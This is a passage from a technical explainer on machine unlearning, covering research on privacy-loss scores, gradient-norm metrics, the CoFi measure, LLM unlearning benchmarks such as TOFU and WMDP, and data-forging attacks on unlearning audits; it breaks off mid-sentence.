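Computing the exact privacy loss would require averaging over many training runs at every step. Sepahvand and colleagues instead save 35 evenly spaced checkpoints from a single run, compute each point's gradient norm at each checkpoint, and use the resulting term for all the steps since the previous checkpoint. This takes about 20 per cent of the training time.

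Most people train without added noise, so the formula has no $\sigma$. Sepahvand and colleagues treat ordinary training as if it had a little noise, with $\sigma$ at most 0.1. At that level, a single step with a gradient of length 1 contributes 91 in the example above, so the total is far too large to guarantee anything. Only the ranking is useful, and it changed little with the assumed $\sigma$. When gradients are much longer than $\sigma$, each term is roughly proportional to the squared norm, so the ranking should resemble that of TracIn's self-influence. Rounding and the order of parallel operations do add some randomness to ordinary training, but nobody has yet used it to prove a guarantee.

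### Do the losses predict how long unlearning takes?

The main tests used ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Sepahvand and colleagues sorted the training images by privacy loss and made five forget sets of 1,000 images each, taken from the lowest values, the highest values, and around the median and the two quartiles. They fine-tuned the model on the retain set and recorded how long it took to come within 5 percentage points of a retrained model, either in accuracy on the forget set or in the success of a membership inference attack. They averaged the results over ten runs.

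Forget sets with higher privacy losses took longer to unlearn, with or without added noise. The same held for a small vision transformer, for forget sets of 100 to 10,000 images, and for a version of fine-tuning that pushes many weights towards zero.

Part of this pattern may reflect where the model starts before unlearning. If a retrained model classifies more than 95 per cent of an easy forget set correctly, a model that fits the whole set is already within the margin and needs no unlearning by that measure. The pattern still supports the score as a predictor of retention, but it is weaker evidence about the speed of unlearning. The margin is also lenient, since Sarmasarkar and colleagues could often tell fine-tuned models from retrained ones with a stronger test.

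Comparing weights gave a similar result. The loss barrier between two models is the extra loss along the straight line between their weights, relative to what the losses at the two ends would suggest. Before unlearning, the barrier between the original and retrained models was larger for forget sets with higher privacy losses. Fine-tuning reduced these barriers to about the level between two retrained models. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) also found larger barriers for a hard forget set than for an easy one.

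The theory covers one point at a time, whereas every forget set in these tests had at least 100 points. Bounds for groups exist, but the earlier one requires a larger $\alpha$ for every added point, which quickly makes it very loose. Sepahvand and colleagues tried a newer bound that compares whole batches of gradients, and it gave about the same value for all their forget sets, even though some took consistently longer to unlearn. The average of the individual losses did predict the order, but no theorem explains why.

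### Are simpler scores good enough?

Sepahvand and colleagues compared the privacy loss with five scores that need less theory to justify: the gradient norm midway through training, the gradient norm at the end, the gradient norm averaged over all 150 epochs, EL2N (the length of the output error) midway through training, and the model's average confidence in the correct label. All five correlated strongly with the privacy loss, the average gradient norm most strongly. However, the plots show averages over 30 groups of images, which hide how much individual images vary.

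The final norm did well here, despite how little it reveals in the two-weight model. The image network was trained with weight decay, which keeps final gradients from vanishing. As in the two-weight model with a small penalty, the final norm can then rank points correctly while greatly understating the differences between them.

Sepahvand and colleagues ranked images by privacy loss, average gradient norm, EL2N and average confidence, then took the top 600, 1,000 and 2,000 from each ranking. The images with the highest privacy losses took longest to unlearn at all three sizes. Privacy loss is therefore useful for building demanding tests, since an unlearning method that succeeds on random images may fail on these.

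All these scores except the final norm require a record of the training run, which people who download a finished model do not have. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) proposes predicting unlearning difficulty from a model's internal circuits instead.

A score from the original run also cannot be used to check the result of unlearning, because it does not depend on the weights after unlearning. In the two-weight model, the lone point's summed self-influence is 0.50 whether unlearning leaves the weights at $(1,1)$, moves them to the retrained $(1,0)$ or overshoots to $(1,-5)$. Two unlearning methods applied to the same model and forget set would always get the same score, even if one left much more of the data's effect behind.

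### Skipping the points that matter least

Training points that had almost no effect on a model may not need unlearning. *When unlearning is free* (Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes ranking all the training data by influence, dropping the lowest few per cent from both the forget set and the retain set, and running an ordinary unlearning method on the rest.

Lowest Gradients, one of the rankings tested by Kleiman and colleagues, is meant to identify points whose gradient norm approaches zero early in training and stays low. This should exclude memorised points whose norm falls only at the end. The ranking takes almost no extra computation if the developer records the norms during training. Kleiman and colleagues tested it by retraining without the lowest-ranked points and measuring the new model's accuracy on those points. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, removing about 2,000 of the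 50,000 images had little effect with any of the rankings. Lowest Gradients did better than rankings based on influence over test images, but worse than those based on self-influence.

Low gradients are still not the same as low memorisation. In CIFAR-100, the 14,000 images ranked lowest by Lowest Gradients and the 14,000 ranked lowest by Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores had a Jaccard similarity (the number of images in both sets divided by the number in at least one) of 0.31, so the two sets shared slightly less than half of their images.

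For the unlearning tests, Kleiman and colleagues switched to a Hessian-based influence estimate and combined it with leading entries from the 2023 competition. Skipping points in both the forget and retain sets cut running time by up to about half. Skipping points only in the forget set cut it by 14 per cent for whole classes of CIFAR-10 and 3.5 per cent for subclasses of CIFAR-100, so most of the larger saving seems to come from training on fewer retained images.

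These times do not include the ranking. Computing the Hessian-based scores for CIFAR-10 took about seven hours on one processor, while skipping points saved about 20 seconds per deleted class. At that rate, it would take roughly 1,260 deletions to save as much time as the ranking took. Lowest Gradients would avoid this computation, but the unlearning tests did not use it.

Accuracy on the forget and retain sets stayed about the same, and so did the success of most membership inference attacks. But one attack, which combined several features of the model's outputs, distinguished forgotten CIFAR-10 images from test images about 96 per cent of the time, both after full unlearning and after skipping. Either the unlearning had failed in both cases or the attack was detecting some difference unrelated to training. Running the attack on retrained models would help show which. The attacks also average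 over the whole forget set, so they could miss traces that only the skipped points left in the model.

Kleiman and colleagues recommend starting by skipping the lowest 4 per cent, and skipping more only while the test results remain acceptable. They found fewer points to skip in CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class instead of CIFAR-10's 5,000, and where each image matters more.

They also warn that points with little individual influence can have a lot together. Suppose the two-weight model's data held 100 copies of $(0,1)$ and their owner asked to have them all deleted. Each copy would have a summed self-influence of 0.005, low enough to skip. Skipping all 100 would leave the prediction at 1, while a model retrained without them would predict 0.

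## What do these scores show on unlearned language models?

Most of the experiments so far used image classifiers. For language models, researchers have begun to test the unlearning scores themselves, using models whose training data they control. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a score distinguishes models that learned the forget set from models that never saw it, and whether a score that rates a model as successfully unlearned still does so after small changes to the model.

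### Faithfulness and robustness

The tests use TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, so a model can learn about them only from TOFU or text based on it. The forget set is 10 per cent of the data, or 400 questions.

To measure faithfulness, Dorna and colleagues trained 60 versions of Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. Half learned the facts in the forget set, from the original answers, paraphrases or biographies. The other half trained on the retain set, in some cases with added text such as wrong answers to the forget-set questions or biographies of celebrities. These variations prevent a score from doing well just because it responds to the format of the text. Faithfulness is the probability that a random model from the first half scores higher than a random model from the second, so random scores would give 0.5.

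The robustness test started with about 400 models from eight unlearning methods. It excluded models that had lost more than 20 per cent of their general performance and, for each score, models that did not count as unlearned by that score. The remaining models were then changed in two ways.

The first change is quantisation, which stores each weight in only 4 bits to save memory. Quantisation adds no information about the authors, so if a score shows more knowledge afterwards, the model probably already had that knowledge and the score failed to detect it.

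The second change is relearning, which here means one more pass of training on the forget set. Any model learns something from this, so the comparison is with a retrained model that goes through the same training. If $\Delta_{\text{ret}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{unl}}$ are the rises in the score for the retrained and the unlearned model, the robustness to relearning is

$$R=\min\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{ret}}}{\Delta_{\text{unl}}},\,1\right).$$

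If the score rises by 0.2 for the retrained model and by 0.5 for the unlearned one, $R$ is 0.4. The unlearned model's faster recovery suggests that it still had some of the knowledge.

Dorna and colleagues combine faithfulness and robustness with a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low, because a constant score would be perfectly robust but useless.

Of the 12 scores compared, the best was extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest. It scored 0.92 for faithfulness, 0.95 for robustness to quantisation and 0.68 for robustness to relearning. Scores based on membership inference were about as faithful but much less robust. The loss-based attack and Min-K%, which averages the log-probabilities of the least likely tokens in a passage, both scored 0.93 for faithfulness, 0.48 for robustness to quantisation and 0.57 for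 robustness to relearning. A model can therefore pass a membership test after unlearning and fail it again once it is quantised. The OpenUnlearning software includes GradNorm, which treats a small gradient as a sign of membership, but the published comparison omits it.

Dorna and colleagues also used the scores to rank unlearning methods. One method, GradDiff, raises the loss on the forget set while training on the retain set. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means fewer memorised answers, it scored 0.97, while the retrained model scored 0.31. GradDiff came first when the methods were ranked by this score and general performance, but last when the ranking also took into account how closely membership scores matched those of a retrained model. The efficacy score has the same fault as the first ranking, because it always counts more forgetting as better.

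### GradNorm on a model for images and text

Chen and colleagues ran similar tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, and this time included GradNorm. They used data from MLLMU-Bench, a privacy benchmark. The table shows seven of the 13 scores they compared.

| Score | Faithfulness | Robustness to quantisation | Robustness to relearning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GradNorm | 0.813 | 1.000 | 0.892 |
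| Loss | 0.813 | 0.988 | 0.703 |
| Min-K% | 0.816 | 0.959 | 0.555 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.586 | 0.753 | 0.297 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.870 | 0.992 | 0.964 |
| BLEU | 0.910 | 0.998 | 0.988 |
| KS test | 0.991 | 0.900 | 0.727 |

Min-K%++ is Min-K% adjusted for how spread out the model's predictions are. ROUGE-L and BLEU measure how much the model's answer overlaps in wording with the correct answer. The KS test compares how likely right answers are relative to wrong ones under the model and under a retrained model.

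GradNorm was the most robust of the membership scores, but it needs a backward pass for every example and distinguished the two groups of models no better than the loss did. The two measures of overlapping wording were more faithful and more robust to relearning, and they need no gradients. The KS test was the most faithful score, but it requires a retrained model.

GradNorm's perfect result for quantisation may be weak evidence of its quality. The result falls below 1 only if the score indicates more knowledge after quantisation than before. Rounding the weights usually makes a model fit its data slightly worse, which tends to lengthen the gradients, and longer gradients count as forgetting under GradNorm. It could therefore get a perfect result even if it missed much of the remaining knowledge.

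These numbers come from one model and one benchmark, so they show that GradNorm can beat chance at identifying which models learned the facts, but not that it usually does. The faithfulness test used 30 training runs, covering six sets of training data at five learning rates, so a difference as small as 0.813 versus 0.816 is too small to be meaningful.

The results for other scores differed greatly between the two studies. The robustness of the loss to quantisation was 0.48 on TOFU and 0.988 here, and the robustness of ROUGE overlap to relearning was 0.48 on TOFU and 0.964 here. GradNorm's results might change as much on another model.

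Some of the difference for quantisation probably comes from the formulas. If a score for remaining knowledge rises from 0.05 to 0.10 after quantisation, Dorna and colleagues take the ratio of the two knowledge scores, which is 0.5. Chen and colleagues take the ratio of the forgetting scores instead. If forgetting is one minus knowledge, it falls only from 0.95 to 0.90, and the ratio is about 0.95. The TOFU test also used only models unlearned at a low learning rate, where quantisation is most likely to reverse the unlearning.

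Chen and colleagues also used GradNorm in the usual way, to tell forgotten examples from comparison examples within a single model. They score each attack by how close it came to random guessing, from 0 for perfect separation to 1 for chance. GradNorm scored 0.536 on the original model and 0.456 on the retrained model, which had never trained on the forget set. It therefore separated the two groups slightly better in the retrained model, so much of the separation must come from other differences between the examples.

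GradNorm's score was 0.000 after three unlearning methods, which means that gradient norms separated the forgotten examples from the others almost perfectly. On the same three models, the loss scored between 0.831 and 0.907, fairly close to chance. Gradient norms therefore revealed an effect of unlearning that the loss mostly did not reveal. But the score doesn't distinguish unusually small gradients on the forgotten examples from unusually large ones, and large ones would suggest that the methods had overcorrected.

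### Comparing gradients before and after unlearning

GradNorm and the efficacy score describe the gradients of one model at a time. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, instead measure how much unlearning changes a model's gradients, and on which kinds of text. For a collection of texts $C$, they compute the average squared derivative of the loss for each parameter:

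$$F_i(C,\theta)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial \ell(x,\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2.$$

These values are the diagonal of the empirical Fisher, and adding them up gives the trace used in the efficacy score. Ataee and Triantafillou keep them as a vector $F$, which they call Concept Fisher or CoFi. If unlearning changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, the CoFi shift is

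$$\Delta\mathrm{CoFi}(C)=\frac{\|F(C,\theta)-F(C,\theta')\|}{\|F(C,\theta)\|}\times 100\%.$$

Suppose a model has two parameters and their values change from (3, 4) to (4, 3). The trace is 7 both times, so the efficacy score stays the same, but the CoFi shift is $\sqrt2/5$, or 28 per cent. But the shift has no sign, so it does not show whether the gradients grew or shrank.

The published percentages may understate large changes, because the calculation uses logarithms, with a small floor for numerical stability. If the shift compares these logarithms, a value that doubles from $10^{-8}$ shows a shift of only about 4 per cent. This would explain why even badly damaged models have single-digit shifts.

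A second measure, Concept Hessian or CHess, is the same kind of relative change for the diagonal of the Hessian. To estimate the diagonal, they draw a random vector $z$ whose entries are all 1 or −1, move the weights slightly along $z$ in both directions, and compare the gradients of the average loss, $\nabla_i L$:

$$H_i\approx\mathbb{E}_z\left[z_i\,\frac{\nabla_i L(\theta+\epsilon z)-\nabla_i L(\theta-\epsilon z)}{2\epsilon}\right],\qquad \epsilon=0.001.$$

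The difference between the gradients mixes all the entries in one row of the Hessian. Multiplying by $z_i$ cancels, on average, all but the diagonal entry. The tests used four random vectors per batch of text for most models, which leaves a lot of noise. The unlearning method ATU barely changed Llama-3.1-8B, with a CoFi shift of 0.03 per cent, but its CHess shift was 22 per cent. On Zephyr-7B, the CHess shift for ATU was about 49 per cent. Only the part of a CHess shift above this background level is evidence about unlearning.

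### Four kinds of change

The tests compare the CoFi shifts on three kinds of text. For WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, the forget text is about dangerous biology and cybersecurity. The adjacent text covers ordinary biology and programming, which the model should keep, and the generic text comes from Wikipedia. Call the three shifts $F$, $A$ and $G$. Ataee and Triantafillou put each unlearned model in the first of these classes that fits:

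- No-op: all the shifts are below 1.5 per cent.
- Globally destructive: $G$ is above 1 per cent and at least 0.75 times the larger of $F$ and $A$.
- Partially localised: $A$ is smaller than $F$.
- Collateral dominant: $A$ is at least as large as $F$.

They chose the threshold of 0.75 after seeing the results on WMDP, where no ratio fell between 0.66 and 0.85. The classification does not use CHess.

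They applied 12 unlearning methods to four language models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows seven of the methods on Llama-3.1-8B with WMDP. The last two columns show how much accuracy the model lost on questions about the forget topics, and how much it regained after a little further training on forget text. Both are in percentage points, averaged over biology and cybersecurity.

| Method | CoFi shift, forget (%) | CoFi shift, adjacent (%) | CoFi shift, generic (%) | Accuracy lost | Accuracy regained |
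|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ATU | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| RMU | 7.05 | 6.04 | 0.24 | 28 | 27 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 6.43 | 6.62 | 0.50 | 31 | 30 |
| NPO | 6.06 | 12.24 | 1.85 | 17 | 16 |
| SimNPO | 6.56 | 11.62 | 2.20 | 18 | 17 |
| DPO | 7.60 | 17.82 | 0.22 | 5 | 6 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.17 | 6.86 | 15.26 | 31 | 0 |

RMU and Adaptive-RMU push the model's internal representations of the forget text towards a random direction. NPO, SimNPO and DPO train the model to favour the original answers less, and gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget text.

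Of the 12 methods, only RMU fell in the partially localised class on this model, and only just. Its shifts were 7.05 per cent for forget text and 6.04 per cent for adjacent text, with overlapping 95 per cent intervals. The gap came entirely from cybersecurity. On biology alone, the shifts were 5.98 and 6.03 per cent, but a separate check of the measurement settings gave 5.66 and 4.81, so the sign of such a small gap is not reliable.

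DPO shifted the scores for adjacent text more than twice as much as the scores for the forget text. Comparing the forget text only with generic Wikipedia text would not have revealed this, because the Wikipedia scores shifted by only 0.22 per cent.

An unlearning method's class also depends on the model. RMU was a no-op on Qwen3-32B, partially localised on both Llama models and collateral dominant on Zephyr-7B. Ataee and Triantafillou therefore warn against treating the class as a property of the method.

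A large gap between the shifts in forget text and adjacent text is weaker evidence of selective unlearning on MUSE-Books, a benchmark for forgetting certain books, than on WMDP. NPO appeared far more precise on MUSE-Books, where it shifted the forget text by 13.29 per cent and the adjacent text by only 0.03 per cent. But the adjacent text in MUSE-Books consists of other books, which are less closely related to the forget text inside the model than WMDP's adjacent text is. To check this, Ataee and Triantafillou listed the parameters with the highest Fisher values for each kind of text. At one list length, the adjacent books shared more of these parameters with Wikipedia than with the forgotten books.

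### Gradient changes and answers

A large CoFi shift on adjacent text may not mean that the model has lost adjacent knowledge. Ataee and Triantafillou compared two gaps across the 12 methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The structural gap is the CoFi shift on forget text minus the shift on adjacent text, and the behavioural gap is the same difference for the relative drop in accuracy. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.13.

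With only 12 methods, this result is also compatible with a moderate correlation in either direction, from about −0.65 to 0.48. The behavioural gap is imprecise too. Accuracy on each adjacent topic came from only 40 questions, so one answer changes it by 2.5 points. Still, the result gives no reason to think the structural gap predicts damage to the model's answers.

The gaps had opposite signs for Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO and DPO, which looked selective when judged by the models' answers but not by their gradients. After DPO, accuracy on the adjacent questions fell by 6.6 per cent of its original value, despite the shift of 17.82 per cent. Ataee and Triantafillou leave open whether CoFi detects changes that have no effect on behaviour or whether the questions fail to detect real damage.

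Their own measurements of perplexity suggest real damage. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it rises as text becomes less predictable to the model. After DPO, perplexity on the adjacent text was about $10^{28}$ times higher. The model could still choose the right answer from a short list, but it could no longer predict ordinary text on the same subjects. On Qwen3-32B, NPO left accuracy on the forget questions slightly above its original level, while perplexity on the forget text rose by a factor of about $10^{40}$. Measuring perplexity takes only forward passes, so finding damage of this size doesn't require gradients.

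However, the perplexity results do not settle whether DPO affected the forget text or the adjacent text more. Perplexity rose about 350 times more on the forget text, but CoFi shifted more on the adjacent text. According to Ataee and Triantafillou, there is no ground truth for where a model stores knowledge, so their checks can show that CoFi does not report spurious changes, but not that it finds the right location.

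### A large shift is not durable removal

Ataee and Triantafillou tested whether methods that change the gradients more also remove knowledge more thoroughly. They trained 11 of the unlearned Llama models on 50 documents from the forget text for five epochs. Models with larger CoFi shifts on the forget text regained more accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.65, whereas we would expect a negative correlation if a large shift meant durable removal.

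The clearest case is RMU, which reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 69.8 to 32.9 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The short training on fifty documents brought it back to 69.4. The model could hardly have learned that much biology from those documents alone, so most of the knowledge must have survived unlearning in a form that the model no longer used.

The correlation does not make CoFi a good predictor of recovery either. A model can only regain accuracy that it has lost, and ATU and the other two no-op methods had lost almost none, so their recovery had to be near zero. The five methods from RMU to DPO in the table regained nearly everything they had lost. Among these five, the rank correlation between the CoFi shift and the accuracy regained is −0.3. The overall correlation therefore depends heavily on the difference between methods that changed the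 model and methods that did not. Ranking the five by accuracy lost before the attack gives exactly the same order as ranking them by accuracy regained.

Low recovery does not prove that unlearning removed the information. After gradient ascent, Llama-3.1-8B regained nothing through relearning, but its general accuracy had already fallen from 65.7 to 26.8 per cent, and a model that damaged cannot easily relearn anything. The large CoFi shift on Wikipedia text, 15.26 per cent, helps here because it distinguishes collapse from resistance to relearning. However, a collapsed model can sometimes recover. Gradient ascent also caused global damage to Zephyr-7B, but relearning partly repaired the whole model, raising accuracy on the forget questions by 16.5 points and general accuracy from 26.3 to 54.5 per cent.

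### Shifts near zero

On TOFU, most methods hardly changed CoFi. Ataee and Triantafillou tried 20 methods, counting versions with added noise. Of these, 19 were no-ops on the smaller Llama model, and 15 were no-ops on each of the other two models.

Ataee and Triantafillou point out that a near-zero shift on TOFU could mean that a method removed the small effect of the forget set or that it did nothing, and they recommend checking the model's answers. The task in TOFU is untraining, which means removing what particular examples added, and undoing a short round of fine-tuning may require very little change. WMDP instead tests the removal of a whole area of knowledge, which should require more.

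A model's behavior can change even when its CoFi shift is near zero. On TOFU, the SPUL method left the CoFi shifts near zero on both Llama models, but perplexity rose about fourfold on the forget text and more than eighteenfold on Wikipedia. SPUL mainly adds trained prompt tokens to the input, so it can change what a model produces with little effect on the gradients that CoFi measures. CoFi also depends on the texts used to compute it, so it could fail to detect a method that works only on questions phrased differently from those texts.

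Most of the other no-ops on TOFU seem more likely to have failed than to have succeeded. Perplexity on the forget text rose by less than 10 per cent, so the models still predicted the answers about as well as before. TOFU's questions are about invented authors, so a model that never trained on them should find the answers much harder to predict. In Dorna and colleagues' tests on a smaller Llama model, the original and retrained models differed clearly on the forget set, scoring 0 and 0.31 respectively for the absence of memorised answers. Measuring the CoFi shift between an original model and a retrained one would show how large the shift should be after successful removal. TOFU is small enough for this to be practical, and Dorna and colleagues have already published models trained without its forget set.

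## Can a score from the final weights alone prove that a point was forgotten?

A score computed from the final weights cannot prove that the model has forgotten a point, because training with the point and training without it can end at the same weights.

### The same weights from different data

In the two-weight model, training on (1,0) and (0,1), both with label 1, ends at weights (1,1). If we replace (0,1) with (0,2), which has label 2, training still ends at (1,1). The first model fully retains (0,1), while the second was never trained on it. Any score computed only from the weights and the point (0,1) is therefore the same for both models.

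*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes forging, a way for a dishonest company to fake a deletion. Suppose the company logs every checkpoint and every batch, and an auditor recomputes each step to check that it leads to the next checkpoint. Processors round numbers differently, so the auditor has to tolerate small errors. The company keeps all the checkpoints but replaces each batch that contained the point with another batch that has almost the same average gradient. The log now looks like a record of training without the point, although the weights have not changed.

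Large batches make forging easier because their average gradients vary less. If the updates from single examples have a total variance of $\sigma^2$, the average over $b$ examples lies within a distance $\tau$ of its mean with probability at least

$$1-\frac{\sigma^2}{b\tau^2}.$$

Two batches that are both within $\tau$ of the mean are within $2\tau$ of each other, so one can replace the other. With $\tau=\sigma/10$ and batches of 1,000, a single batch is this close to the mean with probability at least 90 per cent. But a forger has to succeed at every step, and for a 90 per cent guarantee over 1,000 steps, the bound requires batches of about a million examples. The theorem therefore shows that forging is possible in principle, but not that it is easy.

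Thudi and colleagues also tried this forgery on a small classifier of handwritten digits. They drew many random batches without the chosen image and kept the one whose training step came closest to the recorded checkpoint. With batches of 1,000, the forged step missed that checkpoint by only about $10^{-6}$. They conclude that unlearning is a property of a procedure, not of a set of weights, so an auditor has to check how the company obtained the weights.

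### Is forging practical?

Later work found forging harder than this experiment suggests. In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Baluta and colleagues (2023) give conditions under which no other set of examples could have produced exactly the same step. The conditions held at every checkpoint they sampled, including some that the earlier method had counted as forgeable. The results disagree because the earlier method's definition of forging allows small errors.

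Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, consider zero error tolerance unrealistic unless the auditor has the original hardware and software. They instead measured the errors from honest recomputation. For a digit classifier, these were about $10^{-8}$ on the same type of processor and $10^{-7}$ on a different one. An attack's errors were at least 10,000 times the largest honest ones in the usual 32-bit format when it had to replace every example in a batch, and from about ten to nearly 100,000 times as large when it had to replace only one.

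The gap narrows with less precise number formats. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, replacing one example in a batch of 100 sometimes gave errors as small as those from honest logs. Choosing a threshold is also difficult. With deterministic settings, an honest log from another type of processor can be off by $10^{-6}$, so an auditor who allows only $10^{-8}$ would reject it.

Suliman and colleagues found that an example is easiest to forge when its loss is low. Its gradient is then small, so the attack can swap it for another example with a small gradient and barely change the average gradient. But a forger has to replace the example every time it occurs, including early in training, when its gradient is usually large.

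Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, bound how common suitable replacements are. For inputs of $d$ numbers and a gradient tolerance of $\epsilon$, the volume of suitable inputs is at most proportional to $\epsilon^{(d-r)/2}$, where $r$ is roughly the number of directions in which changing the input hardly affects the gradient. In linear regression $r=2$, so with $d=12$ and $\epsilon=0.01$ this factor is $10^{-10}$. They argue that forged data would therefore look unusual enough for statistical tests to detect. But a forger would search for a replacement rather than draw one at random, and the bound is weak when $r$ is close to $d$.

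All these defences need the training log or the supposed training data. In the two-weight example, the gradient on (0,2) is four times as long as the gradient on (0,1) at the same weights, so a log would distinguish the two training runs even though the final weights do not.

An auditor can instead verify the unlearning procedure. *zkUnlearner* (2025) does this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data, and adds defences against two known forging attacks. But Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management*, point out that running an approximate method faithfully does not guarantee that it removes the data. A proof of execution is therefore most useful for retraining or certified removal, where the procedure comes with a guarantee.

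A score can still be statistical evidence without being proof. Suppose 90 per cent of models that retain a point have a gradient norm below 0.1 on it, compared with 5 per cent of models retrained without it. A norm below 0.1 then makes the odds that the model retains the point 18 times higher. But both percentages have to be measured on other models, and they apply to this one only if the company did not take the score into account when choosing the weights.

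### Changing the gradient without changing the model

As in the earlier ReLU example, rescaling a model's weights can change its gradient norms without changing its predictions. Take the model $f(x)=abx$, with weights $a$ and $b$ and half the squared error as the loss. For a point with $x=1$ and an error of 1, the derivatives of the loss with respect to $a$ and $b$ are $b$ and $a$, so the squared gradient norm is $a^2+b^2$. Changing the weights from $a=b=1$ to $a=10$ and $b=0.1$ keeps the product $ab$ at 1, so every prediction stays the same, but the squared norm rises from 2 to 100.01.

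Dinh and colleagues made a related point about curvature in 2017. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can make a minimum look arbitrarily sharp without changing the function the network computes.

Scores that correct for curvature mostly avoid this problem. If a linear change of variables $\theta=A\phi$ replaces the weights $\theta$ with $\phi$, the gradient becomes $A^{\top}g$ and the Hessian becomes $A^{\top}HA$. Self-influence, leaving out the factor $1/n$, is then

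$$(A^{\top}g)^{\top}(A^{\top}HA)^{-1}A^{\top}g=g^{\top}H^{-1}g,$$

so it doesn't change. For a non-linear change of variables, the Hessian gains a term proportional to the average gradient, which is zero at a minimum.

Damping weakens this protection because it adds the same constant in every direction, whatever the scale of the weights. Suppose the training data for $f(x)=abx$ consists of two points with $x=1$ and labels 0 and 2. The loss is lowest when $ab=1$, where the errors are 1 and −1. Many pairs of weights have this product, so the Hessian is singular and self-influence needs damping. The table gives the scores, which are the same for both points.

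| Weights | Squared gradient norm | Efficacy score | Self-influence, damping 0.01 | Self-influence, damping 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $a=1$, $b=1$ | 2 | 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.667 |
| $a=10$, $b=0.1$ | 100.01 | 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.990 |

With little damping, self-influence is almost the same for both pairs of weights, while the efficacy score falls fiftyfold. With more damping, self-influence differs by about half. Wu and colleagues note that when a network's Hessian is singular, a damped inverse gives only a substitute for the change that retraining would cause.

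Scores based only on outputs, such as EL2N, do not change when the weights are rescaled in a way that preserves the outputs. Another partial remedy is to divide a point's gradient norm by the norm for comparable unseen examples in the same model. In $f(x)=abx$, rescaling multiplies both norms equally, so their ratio stays the same. In a deeper network, rescaling changes how much each layer contributes to the norm, so the ratio can still change.

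This matters even when nobody is cheating, because unlearning methods change the scale of the weights in different ways. Triantafillou and colleagues describe competition entries that reset some layers and one that removed 99 per cent of the weights. A difference in gradient norm between two such models could come partly from these changes in scale.

### What value should a forgotten point have?

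A successful score should match the retrained model's, which is often far from either extreme. Wu and colleagues prove a simple result for random deletions. Let the training examples be independent draws from a population $P$, choose the forget set at random, and let $\theta_R$ be the weights after retraining on the rest. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_F(\theta_R)\mid\text{retained data}\big]=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[\ell(z,\theta_R)\big],$$

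where $L_F$ is the average loss on the forget set. The retrained weights depend only on the retained examples, so the forgotten ones are new to the model and have the same expected loss as any other new data. A method that keeps raising the loss on the forget set beyond this level moves away from the retrained model.

The same argument applies to accuracy and, if its average is finite, to the squared gradient norm. If a retrained model has an empirical Fisher trace of 4 on new data, its expected trace on a randomly chosen forget set is also 4, for an efficacy score of about 0.25. A method that lowers the score to 0.01 has lowered it further than retraining would.

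This suggests comparing the trace on the forget set with the trace on test data in the same unlearned model, which requires no retraining. If the deleted points were chosen at random, a difference too large to be chance is evidence that unlearning removed too little or too much. Similar traces are much weaker evidence that unlearning worked, because a ruined model may perform equally badly on both sets.

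Real deletion requests are seldom random, though. Someone might ask to delete 20 photographs of their own face, which resemble each other more than they resemble anything left in the data. A model retrained without them would probably do worse on them than on ordinary test photographs. In the extreme case, the request covers a whole class, and the retrained model has no examples of that class to learn from.

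The result also concerns an average, while the right value differs from point to point. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) call this the missing targets problem in *Attribute-to-Delete*. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.01 on each of two photographs it should forget, and a model retrained without them would have losses of 0.05 and 3. If unlearning raises both losses at a similar rate, the first loss passes its target long before the second reaches its own, so at least one is wrong whenever unlearning stops.

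Datamodel Matching predicts the retrained model's output for each example, then fine-tunes the original model to match the predictions. One way to build the predictor is to train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a linear regression of their outputs on which examples each subset contained. On CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet, the method came close to the quality of full retraining with much less computation. But if the predictor comes from many trained models, much of the computation happens before the deletion request.

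### Training a model to get a good score

A score becomes less informative when developers train models to improve it. In $f(x)=abx$, for example, a developer can bring the efficacy score as close to zero as they want by making $a$ larger and $b$ smaller while keeping $ab$ fixed. The model has forgotten nothing, and accuracy tests cannot reveal the change because every prediction stays the same.

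Aiming for the retrained model's score is safer, but matching it still doesn't prove that the point was forgotten. In the two-weight model, the weights $(1,2)$ give the same gradient norm on (0,1) as the retrained weights $(1,0)$, because the norm doesn't depend on whether the prediction is too high or too low. Yet they predict 2 instead of 0.

Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that entrants in the 2023 competition developed their methods by repeatedly trying to improve their scores on the organisers' measure. In *Deep Unlearn*, Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) tested 18 methods, including seven high-ranking entries, on five datasets and two types of network. The competition's best method was less reliable in these new settings. This is only weak evidence that entrants had exploited the measure, because a method tuned on one dataset often does worse on others.

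### Tests that supply a reference

To estimate $\varepsilon$ for each forgotten photograph, the competition organisers searched for the confidence threshold, or pair of thresholds, that best separated unlearned models from retrained ones. If $p$ is the share of unlearned models that this rule mistakes for retrained ones and $q$ is the share of retrained models that it mistakes for unlearned ones, the estimate for that photograph is

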